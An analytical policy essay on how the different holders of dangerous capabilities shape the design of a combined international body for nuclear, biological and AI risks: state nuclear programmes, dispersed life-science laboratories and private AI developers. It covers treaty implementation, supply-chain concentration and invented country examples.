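# How state-run nuclear programs, dispersed life-science labs and private AI firms shape the design of a combined institution

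## What a combined institution would do and how treaties reach private actors

Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI systems could each kill vast numbers of people across borders. International law deals with them separately. A specialised agency inspects nuclear facilities, a treaty bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors, and no treaty yet limits the most dangerous AI work. Several scholars and campaign groups have suggested handling extreme technological risks together. The most ambitious version is a *combined institution*, one international body with duties covering nuclear, biological and AI hazards.

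The combined institution's daily work would probably look like that of existing arms-control bodies. Staff would collect declarations about dangerous materials and projects, send inspectors to check them, set technical standards and report breaches to governments. The institution would also have to offer its members benefits. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses, and found that the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies both help members with peaceful applications. Such help gives countries a reason to join, and it gives the body a *dual mandate* to promote a technology and police it.

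The *holder* of a dangerous capability is the government, laboratory or company with practical control of it. In the nuclear field, governments and a few suppliers hold most of the important capabilities. In the life sciences, the holders are thousands of university, public and pharmaceutical laboratories. In AI, they are a small number of *frontier developers*, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Because treaties are agreements between states, a nuclear treaty places duties directly on most of the important holders, while an AI treaty would place them on governments that mostly do not build the models.

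### What people have proposed

The fullest proposal for joint oversight is Grant Wilson's 2013 paper *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, which outlined a single treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, but not nuclear weapons. Wilson, a lawyer at the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, expected the three technologies to merge, for instance in an AI system that invents new biological tools. He thought separate treaties would leave gaps where the technologies overlapped. He also wanted regulators to be able to add newly discovered dangers without negotiating a new treaty.

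Under his plan, a body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil-society representatives would have regulatory authority in every member country, roughly like the US Environmental Protection Agency's at home. Once these experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, states would have to restrict it, and its promoters might have to rebut the concern before they could continue. Facilities above a certain threshold of danger would register internationally, give notice of regulated work and open their records to international authorities. Substandard facilities would pay fines, and governments would pay for significant damage resulting from their own failure to regulate. A majority or two-thirds of member states could overturn the experts' decisions.

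This is much more power than any arms-control agency has, and Wilson's override vote is a sensible concession to governments that would resist it. The weaker part of his proposal is its focus on one kind of holder, the laboratory. That focus fits bioengineering, which he considered the only immediate danger of the three, and he did insist on equal rules for publicly and privately funded science. But his treaty's seven mechanisms include no plan for funding, and they apply to a university department and a giant company in much the same way.

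Wilson was also unsure where to put the new regime. He considered the United Nations and the World Health Organization. In a 2013 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he and Seth Baum also considered the UN Environment Programme, which already worked on biosafety and nanotechnology. AI and engineered viruses seemed to fall outside its mandate, and Wilson and Baum thought a new body was perhaps the best option. It would begin by studying the technologies.

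Later proposals take in more hazards but ask for weaker powers. In an open letter to the UN Secretary-General, The Millennium Project (2021), a futures research network, and its allies asked for a feasibility study of a UN Office of Strategic Threats that would coordinate research. Newswire's *200 Leaders Call for New UN Office to Coordinate Global Research* lists nuclear escalation, severe pandemics and loss of control over AI among the threats, alongside asteroid collisions and the weakening of the Earth's magnetic field. An office with that remit could warn governments about threats, but it would have no access to laboratories. *Planet in peril*, by the historian Michael Bess (2023), covers climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, and proposes gradual reform of the United Nations over the coming century. The European Leadership Network's *How to save the world* (2025) likewise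 calls for a systemic international approach to nuclear, climate, biological and technological risks. The InterAction Council, an association of former heads of government, has published a proposal for a Global Existential Security Threats Board.

Writers on AI mostly borrow from the other fields without proposing to combine them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) applies principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties to a proposed moratorium on dangerous AI development. (*Compute* means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models.) *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* sketches a political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and a joint laboratory, all for AI. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) comes closer to joint oversight. It suggests that the chemical weapons organisation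 and a UN group on biological risk share information and develop common tests for AI-related weapons risks. The two bodies would stay separate and keep their present powers.

No worked-out plan for a single nuclear, biological and AI body appears to exist, though one may have been missed. Two literature reviews also suggest this. *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models by function, such as building scientific consensus or enforcing restrictions, and none of the models is a body for several hazards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of their authors doubt that AI governance should copy any single institution, and several prefer combining functions from different ones.

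Ryan Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, opposes a broad agency even for AI alone, without nuclear and biological hazards added. He argues that a handful of states dominate the nuclear sector while firms, start-ups and universities drive AI, so an agency built to check governments and nuclear plants would suit AI badly. He adds that governments roughly agree on what a nuclear risk is but disagree about AI. That disagreement is a serious obstacle. The point about private firms is less decisive, partly because Nabil also observes that AI capability is concentrated in a few countries and companies, and partly because inspectors already visit private chemical plants under a treaty between states.

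### The bodies that exist now

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and uses checks on nuclear material, known as *safeguards*, to verify that states do not divert it to weapons. Wasil and colleagues describe a 35-country Board of Governors, with 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected by the General Conference of all members for two-year terms. The agency cannot punish anyone, but if the Board concludes that a state has broken its commitments, it can take the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. That happened to Iran after an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002.

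The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate, and talks on creating one collapsed in 2001. A small support unit handles administration, governments exchange information voluntarily, and members review the science at periodic conferences. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party to the convention, which defectors later revealed. United Nations University notes that the lack of verification still causes distrust among members fifty years on.

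The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW oversees the destruction of stockpiles, makes routine inspections and can investigate alleged breaches. Members elect a 41-country Executive Council. When Syria used chemical weapons on civilians and failed to cooperate with inspectors, the other parties only suspended some of its rights.

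Several newer bodies and agreements cover AI, but none is equivalent to the IAEA. National AI safety or security institutes, of which Britain's is the best known, test models and study how to measure their dangers, mostly with access that companies grant voluntarily. The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union, and the Commission has the legal power to demand documents and impose fines. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others talk. Neither can inspect, and both deal only with non-military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also lists principles, declarations and a 2024 Council of Europe convention.

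### From a treaty to a laboratory or a company

A treaty binds the states that join it, called *states parties*, but does not ordinarily bind private actors such as virologists or software companies. States reach them through *national implementation*, the laws and agencies that make a state's treaty duties binding on people and companies in its territory. Existing conventions already rely on this. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent banned activities anywhere under its jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter and requires criminal laws and a named national authority that deals with the OPCW. A state under full IAEA safeguards must keep its own system for accounting for nuclear material, which the agency's inspectors check.

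In an invented example, the country of Norvania joins a new treaty under a combined institution and has twelve months to pass a law. Parliament makes it a crime to run certain experiments without a licence, including any that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. It also creates a Biosafety Authority with eight inspectors. The Karsholm Institute, a private laboratory, wants to modify an influenza virus. It applies to the authority, shows that its building and staff meet the standard, and receives a two-year licence. Inspectors visit every year. The government includes the project in its annual declaration to the combined institution, whose own inspectors may then ask to see it, accompanied by Norvanian officials. Throughout, Karsholm deals with Norvanian law rather than with the treaty itself.

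Suppose the virus escapes. Under the general rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a private laboratory's actions do not normally count as the state's. Norvania is still responsible for its own conduct. If parliament never passed the law, or the authority issued the licence carelessly or skipped its inspections, Norvania has broken its duty and owes reparation. If a ministry directed the experiment, the experiment counts as Norvania's own act. But if the authority did everything the treaty required and the virus escaped anyway, Norvania may owe nothing to neighbouring states whose citizens die.

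Treaty drafters can close that gap. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, even when private companies carry them out, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise those companies. Wilson's liability rule is narrower, because governments pay only when damage follows from a failure to regulate. A stricter rule would give governments a strong reason to watch their laboratories closely, but it would discourage them just as strongly from joining the treaty.

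Some lawyers think states already have a duty to control AI, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for an international obligation to regulate it. Even if courts accepted such an obligation, it would be too general to determine which training runs need a licence or when a national regulator should refuse one. A treaty or domestic law would still have to set those specific duties.

Suppose a frontier developer called Tessaly Systems has its head office in Norvania. The treaty requires companies to get a licence before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Norvania copies the rule into its law, names an AI regulator and sets a maximum fine of $20 million. Tessaly has 30 percent of its compute in Norvania and 70 percent in Velland, a country outside the treaty. Formally, the chain from treaty to company is the same as Karsholm's. *New AI safety treaty paper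 out* announces a proposal that relies on the same chain, under which states parties bear the final responsibility for enforcement, including pausing the development of a model where necessary.

Tessaly can get around this in several ways. Norvanian inspectors cannot enter a data centre in Velland without Velland's consent. If Tessaly trains through a Velland subsidiary, Norvania's law may not apply, unless parliament wrote it to cover subsidiaries abroad. If waiting three months for a licence costs Tessaly $600 million in sales, breaking the law and paying the maximum fine saves it $580 million. And if Tessaly publishes the result as an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, withdrawing the licence afterwards does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

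Karsholm's chain can also fail, though for more mundane reasons. Eight inspectors working in pairs can cover 40 laboratories a year if each pair makes ten visits. If Norvania comes to have 120 laboratories, they can visit each one only every three years. Wilson proposed capping the number of dangerous laboratories at what regulators can effectively oversee, which is logical but would be very unpopular with scientists. The law may also cover publicly funded work and miss private work. Wilson pointed out that the US biosecurity advisory board addressed its training recommendations to federally funded institutions while privately funded research was growing.

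A holder may also move to another country. Wilson cites the physicist Richard Seed, who threatened to take his human cloning project to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. The Security Council partly dealt with this problem for weapons in Resolution 1540 of 2004, but there is no such resolution for AI models. Resolution 1540 obliges every UN member to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, whichever treaties the country has joined.

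The hardest failure to repair occurs when the state that should enforce a rule wants to do what the rule forbids. No licensing law would have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, because the authority and the offender worked for the same government. A milder version of this problem seems likely in AI, where a government may regard its leading developer as a national asset and enforce the rules leniently. International inspection exists largely because of this problem, but the IAEA's experience suggests that inspectors can expose a violation and then have to wait for governments to act on it.

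A more drastic design would do without the chain. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international organisation a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz recounts that it failed amid Cold War tension and disputes over sovereignty, and that the Soviet Union, on one reading, saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. The same design for AI would take the business away from existing companies, and their home governments would have to agree.

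### Four decisions that depend on the holder

A designer who keeps the chain has to settle four matters, and the right answer to each may differ between the three hazards. The most basic is membership. States have to be parties, since only they can pass and enforce the laws, but a body of states alone would have little inside knowledge of frontier AI. The designer must therefore decide whether laboratories and developers get seats, votes, an advisory role or no role.

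A combined institution would also have to decide what its inspectors examine. Nuclear inspectors can count material. In biology and AI, inspectors could examine the holder's premises or records, or check only whether the national regulator is doing its job. Checking the regulator may be the only affordable choice for Karsholm and its 119 neighbours, while direct visits look more realistic for a handful of Tessalys.

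A combined institution would also need funding. International bodies usually rely on *assessed contributions*, dues that member states must pay, most often in proportion to national income. That seems natural where governments control the hazard. Where companies profit from it, the institution could charge them an *industry fee* for their own oversight, but a university laboratory with a small grant could hardly afford one.

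Those who fund the institution, join it or supply its experts also gain influence over it, so it needs safeguards against *capture*, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of those it oversees or depends on instead of its public purpose. Powerful governments are the most likely to capture a nuclear agency, and the IAEA's Board already reserves thirteen seats for countries with advanced nuclear industries. An AI inspectorate would have to recruit many of its specialists from the companies it inspects, and some would expect to return to them.

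## Identifying who holds the dangerous capability in each domain

A designer cannot settle membership, inspection or funding without knowing who holds the dangerous capability. It helps to know how many holders there are, who owns them, how many states host them, and how quickly new ones appear. If there are few holders, direct inspection is affordable. Public ownership lets a government give orders where it would otherwise need a law. If two states host nearly every holder, a treaty can work with few members, but it will fail if either state refuses to join. If new holders appear every few months, rules that depend on a fixed list soon go out of date.

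Suppliers should be counted separately from the holders of a dangerous capability. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, trains no frontier models, and a firm that sells high-strength steel for centrifuges has no nuclear weapons. But a supplier that nobody can replace has some power over every holder that buys from it.

### Nuclear weapons, fuel plants and reactors

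Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Governments own all the warheads. New owners appear slowly. The United States tested its first weapon in 1945, North Korea tested its first in 2006, and no state has joined since. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990.

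More states can make the material for a nuclear weapon than have nuclear weapons. Enrichment plants raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and weapons about 90 percent, but the same kind of centrifuge can produce both. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The owner of either kind of plant has a much more dangerous capability than a utility that buys fuel, burns it and stores the waste.

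Four companies do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment: Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), Orano and Urenco. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *More than We Need* notes that Rosatom, a Russian state corporation, owns the large Ural plant at Novouralsk. The Chinese state owns CNNC, and the French state controls Orano. World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels* says that Urenco has plants in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States and earned revenue of €2.09 billion in 2025. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, share the rest, so one of the four companies has substantial private ownership. Perhaps half a dozen other states, including Japan, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea, have built smaller plants.

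Most of the growth in enrichment capacity is at companies that already enrich uranium. The industry measures capacity in separative work units (SWU), the effort needed to separate isotopes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) describes Urenco's plan to raise its Dutch plant's capacity from 5.1 million SWU a year in 2025 to about 6.6 million by 2030, with a smaller increase in Germany. Urenco's American plant produces about 4.3 million SWU a year, which the company told Power Magazine is about a third of US demand. Urenco is adding another 2.1 million there.

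New owners of enrichment plants are most likely to appear in the United States. The American Nuclear Society's *Panelists talk domestic enrichment expansion at Global 2026* (2026) reports that Urenco, Centrus Energy, General Matter and Global Laser Enrichment are launching or expanding enrichment there. Centrus is still tiny by comparison. Its existing cascade of 16 centrifuges can make 900 kilograms a year of high-assay low-enriched uranium, a richer fuel for advanced reactors, and it plans to add 120 centrifuges. A fifth company, BWXT, plans a pilot plant under a contract for "unobligated" uranium, which is not covered by a promise to a foreign supplier that it will be used only for peaceful purposes. There may therefore be more private enrichers, but with the government as an important customer.

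Fewer organizations own reprocessing plants. Orano runs the largest commercial one, at La Hague in France. Rosatom and the Indian government run others, and Britain closed its last one in 2022. Japan's Rokkasho plant, under construction since 1993, belongs to a company owned by the country's electricity utilities.

The plants that convert uranium into the gas used in centrifuges, an earlier step in the fuel chain, have more varied owners. The WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities* (2026) lists Cameco, a Canadian company with private shareholders, alongside CNNC, Orano and the Argentine and Iranian atomic energy agencies. Orano's main plant can convert 15,000 tonnes a year, while Argentina's can convert 64. A designer should be careful with lists like this one, which gives Iran's Isfahan plant a capacity of 193 tonnes although Israel and the United States bombed the site in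 June 2025.

A little over 400 power reactors operate in about 30 countries, and their owners range from ministries to publicly traded companies. The companies that design and export reactors are mostly state-controlled. Russia, the dominant exporter, sells through Rosatom. China has CNNC and China General Nuclear, both state-owned. The French government has owned all of EDF since 2023, and the South Korean government controls KEPCO. The main exception is Westinghouse, an American company owned by two Canadian firms, Brookfield and Cameco.

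The World Nuclear Association's *Export Controls Report* describes how nuclear power began as a state-controlled industry and grew into a competitive world market under national controls. That market connects private holders to foreign governments. In 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian low-enriched uranium but allowed waivers for buyers with no alternative. According to *Medical Radioisotopes* (2026), Russia still supplied 26 percent of the enrichment services for US reactors in 2025, so a privately owned American power station may run on fuel that a Russian state corporation enriched.

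### Laboratories, pathogens and synthetic DNA

The life sciences have no equivalent of the warhead count, so the usual substitute is the number of *high-containment laboratories*, those at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two strictest of four levels. Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola, which kill many of the people they infect and have few treatments. Level 3 covers tuberculosis, anthrax and much of the work on dangerous coronaviruses.

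There are few level-4 laboratories. Global BioLabs, a mapping project at King's College London and George Mason University, listed 69 in 27 countries in 2023, up from 59 in 23 countries in 2021. Fifty-one of the 69 were operating, and the others were under construction or planned.

On 2021 figures, the state runs about four-fifths of the laboratories that handle the most lethal viruses, so the picture of scattered academics does not fit them. A mapping that sorted these laboratories by owner found that government public-health institutes ran about 60 percent, biodefence agencies about 20 percent and universities the remaining 20 percent.

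Life-science laboratories become widely dispersed at biosafety level 3, where they number in the thousands and belong to hospitals, universities, veterinary services, vaccine manufacturers and armies. No international register covers them, and some governments do not know how many their countries have.

A country can also count the organisations permitted to handle particular pathogens. The US Federal Select Agent Program keeps a register of them, which includes universities, companies and government laboratories. The number registered fell from 291 in 2015 to about 230 in recent years, possibly because some institutions gave up listed pathogens to avoid the paperwork. The register does not cover work on unlisted pathogens.

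Another group is the suppliers of synthetic DNA, which print genetic sequences to order. A customer can obtain the parts of a virus from them without obtaining the virus itself. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders and customers, began with five companies in 2009 and now has several dozen. It estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Capacity outside the consortium is harder to count, and some customers may become suppliers themselves by using benchtop machines that print DNA in their own laboratories.

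The number of holders depends heavily on what the law calls dangerous. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, hold smallpox virus with the World Health Organization's approval, and governments run both. Measured by approved smallpox stocks, biology is more concentrated than the nuclear field. But in 2017 a team at the University of Alberta announced that it had assembled horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by post for about $100,000. Horsepox is not a known danger to people, so a register of dangerous pathogens would probably have missed the project. The method was worrying because a similar one might recreate smallpox.

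The number of holders in a country depends on how its parliament defines one. Suppose Norvania, the invented country whose Biosafety Authority has eight inspectors and can make 40 visits a year, has 120 high-containment laboratories. Thirty of them store a pathogen on the national danger list, and five run experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily. Three more groups run such experiments in ordinary level-2 university buildings because the virus they start with is harmless to people. Norvania has 120 holders if parliament defines them by building, 30 if it uses the list of pathogens, and eight if it uses the type of experiment, including the three that the count of buildings misses. Under the third definition, the authority could visit every holder five times a year, but stocks of anthrax would go uninspected.

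None of the three definitions is sufficient alone. The type of experiment seems the best guide to the risk of a new pandemic, and the list of pathogens is a better guide to the risk of theft. The count of buildings is the easiest to verify from outside the country, which probably explains its popularity, but a designer learns the least from it about what people do inside.

### AI developers, their suppliers and open-weight models

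Frontier AI has the fewest holders. Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Other countries have developers too, such as Mistral in France, but nearly all of those at or near the frontier are in the United States and China.

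Few organizations can afford to train the most advanced AI models. Belfield used estimates that training cost $50,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2. He expected another 10,000-fold increase in computing by 2030, at a total cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought no university, start-up or open-source group could raise that much.

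Newcomers have done better than this suggests. xAI started in 2023 and was competing with the leaders about two years later, though its founder was very rich. DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, came close to the American companies in January 2025. It reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model, which excludes earlier experiments and chip purchases. Neither case refutes Belfield's claim, which concerned the much larger runs he expected later. But they do mean that a treaty with a fixed list of companies would need revision every year or two.

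The developers depend on suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each step of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use when they examine mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. If one company has 50 percent of a market and two others have 25 percent each, the index is 2,500 + 625 + 625, or 3,750. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration, in this case about 2.7.

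Akimitsu found that concentration was lowest in the use of AI models, which scored about 1,150 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, equivalent to nearly nine equal-sized companies. The cloud platforms that host most large training runs scored 1,410, equivalent to about seven. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, scored 4,174 because three firms make essentially all of it. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor, scored 8,100. Leading-edge lithography, where ASML is the only supplier, scored the maximum of 10,000.

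Akimitsu's low figure for models measures whose models people use, and people use many cheap models that are nowhere near the frontier. A company with a small share of usage might still have the most dangerous system. The upstream figures are more informative for a treaty, because a developer that cannot obtain memory or packaging has no good substitute. Akimitsu also points out that these inputs are a small part of the final cost, so suppliers have power over buyers mainly because they can cut off the supply, which would do much more harm than raising the price.

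The factories are also few. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that fewer than 20 fabrication plants are necessary for AI chips. According to Belfield, the companies with near-monopolies in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and reports from only six companies would be enough to start a register of the most advanced chips. That register would omit China's own production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also describes the supply chain as narrow enough to monitor, but notes that China's emerging domestic supply chain already makes some notable AI chips.

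Open-weight models make it much harder to identify everyone who holds a dangerous capability, because nobody knows how many people run them. The important figure is then the lag between the best models of any kind and the best ones that anyone can download. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag averaged about three months. A year earlier, it had found lags of 5 to 22 months on individual benchmarks. Epoch used different methods for the two estimates, so the lag may not have shrunk as much as they suggest.

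Suppose Tessaly Systems, the invented developer based in Norvania, finishes a closed model on 1 March that can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack. If the average three-month lag applied to that skill, a downloadable model could do the same by early June. The capability would spread from one company to an unknown number of people in about the time Norvania's regulator takes to process a licence.

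Sastry, Belfield and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that nuclear technology has no close equivalent to a published AI model. Knowing how a bomb works is often not enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. Training a model is expensive, but once it is published, someone with moderate expertise can use it without paying for the training. A synthetic virus is a closer comparison because its genetic sequence can also be sent as a file, although the recipient needs laboratory skills to turn it into anything dangerous.

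### Belfield's comparison of nuclear and AI suppliers

Belfield argued that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. He wrote that each controlled dual-use nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. If he is right, an AI treaty would need the cooperation of fewer suppliers than the nuclear regime does.

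The nuclear half of the comparison comes from Belfield's earlier paper with Sastry and colleagues. They took it from *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation*, a 480-page textbook that James Doyle edited in 2019, and gave no page number. Belfield therefore got the range third-hand, without the list of goods or the method used to count them.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) lists the goods in question. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the group as an informal one whose member states voluntarily agree on export guidelines. One of the NSG's two lists covers items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuges. The other covers dual-use goods, such as machine tools, carbon fibre and pressure gauges, which also have ordinary industrial uses. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) quotes the IAEA's explanation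 that dual-use goods fall outside the export rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they have these other uses.

Governments paid little attention to such goods until 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had imported them for a fairly sophisticated weapons programme. *The Power of Integrators, Financiers, and Insurers to Reduce Proliferation Risks*, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes how controls tightened afterwards. The goods are hard to control partly because so many factories have a legitimate reason to make them.

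The comparison sets general-purpose nuclear goods against the most specialised steps in chipmaking. A lithography machine for leading-edge chips is much more like a centrifuge than a machine tool. Urenco and Orano jointly own the company that supplies centrifuges for their commercial plants, and Rosatom and CNNC make their own. That makes three main sources of commercial centrifuges, or four with Centrus, which is close to the one to three companies that Belfield found in AI.

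His choice of figures also widens the gap. The range of 6 to 59 is supposed to cover every good on the nuclear list, but "many steps" in the AI chain leaves out the less concentrated ones. By Akimitsu's figures, cloud computing is about as concentrated as a market of seven equal companies, which would put it inside the nuclear range. Servers, cooling equipment and power transformers would probably fall inside it too.

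The textbook's range may also leave out some countries. King's College London's *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016) counts manufacturers of selected controlled goods, but only in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If the textbook's range rests on a similar count, it is not "worldwide" and the true numbers are higher. Higher numbers would favour Belfield's conclusion, but they would not make the categories any more alike.

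Belfield's conclusion may still hold for other reasons. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all built centrifuge plants despite export controls, and a centrifuge of 1970s design can still make material for a bomb, but no state has reproduced ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. Belfield also points out that frontier developers must keep buying new chips because old ones soon become uncompetitive. The difficulty of replacing a supplier is better evidence than the number of manufacturers, and it suggests that the chip supply chain gives governments an unusually strong hold for now. China's progress is the main reason to doubt that this will last.

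### Where the labels fail

A treaty would misclassify many holders of dangerous capabilities if its rules used the convenient labels of "states" for nuclear holders, "laboratories" for biological holders and "companies" for AI holders.

Private companies do much of the work in the American nuclear sector. Constellation Energy, which has private shareholders, operates more reactors than any other US company. Contractors also run the weapons laboratories. A subsidiary of Honeywell manages Sandia, and a partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research organisation Battelle manages Los Alamos. The government owns the sites and the weapons, sets the tasks and pays for the work, but the contractors employ most of the scientists. Britain had a similar arrangement at its Atomic Weapons Establishment until 2021, when the government took back ownership of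 the company.

The US government can direct Los Alamos through a contract almost as firmly as it could direct a ministry, so the weapons effectively remain in state hands. The utilities are a more important exception because they are businesses with shareholders, trade secrets and lawyers. But the IAEA has long inspected similar businesses in countries under full safeguards, so private ownership is not new to its inspectors.

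In the life sciences the exceptions are more awkward, because the state plays several roles. It runs most level-4 laboratories. Some belong to the armed forces, including the US Army's institute at Fort Detrick, to which investigators traced the anthrax in the letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The state also funds laboratories it doesn't run. After those attacks the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for two national biocontainment laboratories and about a dozen regional ones, most at universities. The universities own the buildings and employ the staff, but the work depends heavily on federal grants.

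That gives a few public funders influence over many nominally independent holders. In May 2025, a US executive order stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible, in countries such as China and paused it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. The order affected university laboratories without naming any of them, but it had much less effect on privately funded work, the same gap that Wilson noticed in American biosecurity training. For academic laboratories, a designer might get further by persuading ten large funders to adopt common conditions than by registering thousands of buildings.

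Public and private holders sometimes cannot be separated. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England, where a government-funded animal health institute and a private vaccine company, Merial, shared a drainage system. Investigators thought the virus had probably leaked from the old pipes, but could not establish which of the two had released it. The two had also disagreed about who should pay for repairs. A rule that classed the institute as a public holder and Merial as a private one would not have got the shared pipes repaired.

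Calling AI firms "private" can obscure the government's role. The US Department of Defense was a customer of Anthropic, and early in 2026 the two fell out publicly over military uses of Anthropic's model Claude. Chesterman (2026) recounts in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, asked that Claude not make lethal decisions or carry out mass domestic surveillance. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. It responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

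Anthropic could write limits into its contract, and the department could not build an equivalent model that week. But the department could hurt the company commercially for insisting on those limits. A nuclear weapons contractor could hardly have started such a dispute, because it does not own what it makes.

A more direct intervention followed in June 2026, when a US government directive led Anthropic to disable two of its models for 18 days. The company had trained the models and still owned them, but the directive overrode its decision to keep offering them. If a holder is whoever has practical control, the government was also a holder of those two models for those 18 days. A designer can't infer from either episode how other governments would treat their developers, but both make it hard to regard frontier AI as a purely private matter, even in the United States.

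### Private decisions and state power in AI

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, nevertheless thinks the important decisions have moved to companies, which choose what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it. Governments keep their legal authority, but he says it "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most." He adds that much of the economy now depends on these companies' success, which makes them harder to restrain.

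He gives the example of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, states committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but they could only call on technology companies to respect human rights.

That example is weaker than it seems, because UN documents normally address companies in this way. States could have promised to pass laws binding the developers, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did for chemical plants, but they chose not to, so the compact is better evidence that states were unwilling than that they were unable. Chesterman's evidence about expertise is stronger. A government that wants to know what a new model can do usually has to ask the company for access, and the company decides how long to test the model before release. Nuclear regulators started from a better position because governments had built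 the first reactors and bombs.

Chesterman's own essay provides much of the evidence that states still have power, and he does not claim that they have become powerless. Export controls on chips are the clearest example. Since October 2022 the United States, with help from allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The companies that Akimitsu places at the most concentrated steps all operate under some government's export law. Even ASML, which has no competitor at the leading edge, needs a Dutch licence to sell its best machines to China.

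States also decide who may buy and sell in their markets. In September 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, Chinese regulators told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, could do little about it. Some governments also own part of the industry. The United States took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Taiwan's government has long held a smaller share of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

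State control is less steady than this list suggests. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule extended export controls to the parameters of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on chips. By mid-2026 worries about cyberattacks had led the same administration to arrange government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Chesterman notes that this scrutiny was voluntary and that its benchmarking process was classified. A developer in 2026 could reasonably expect the government to intervene, but would have struggled to predict how.

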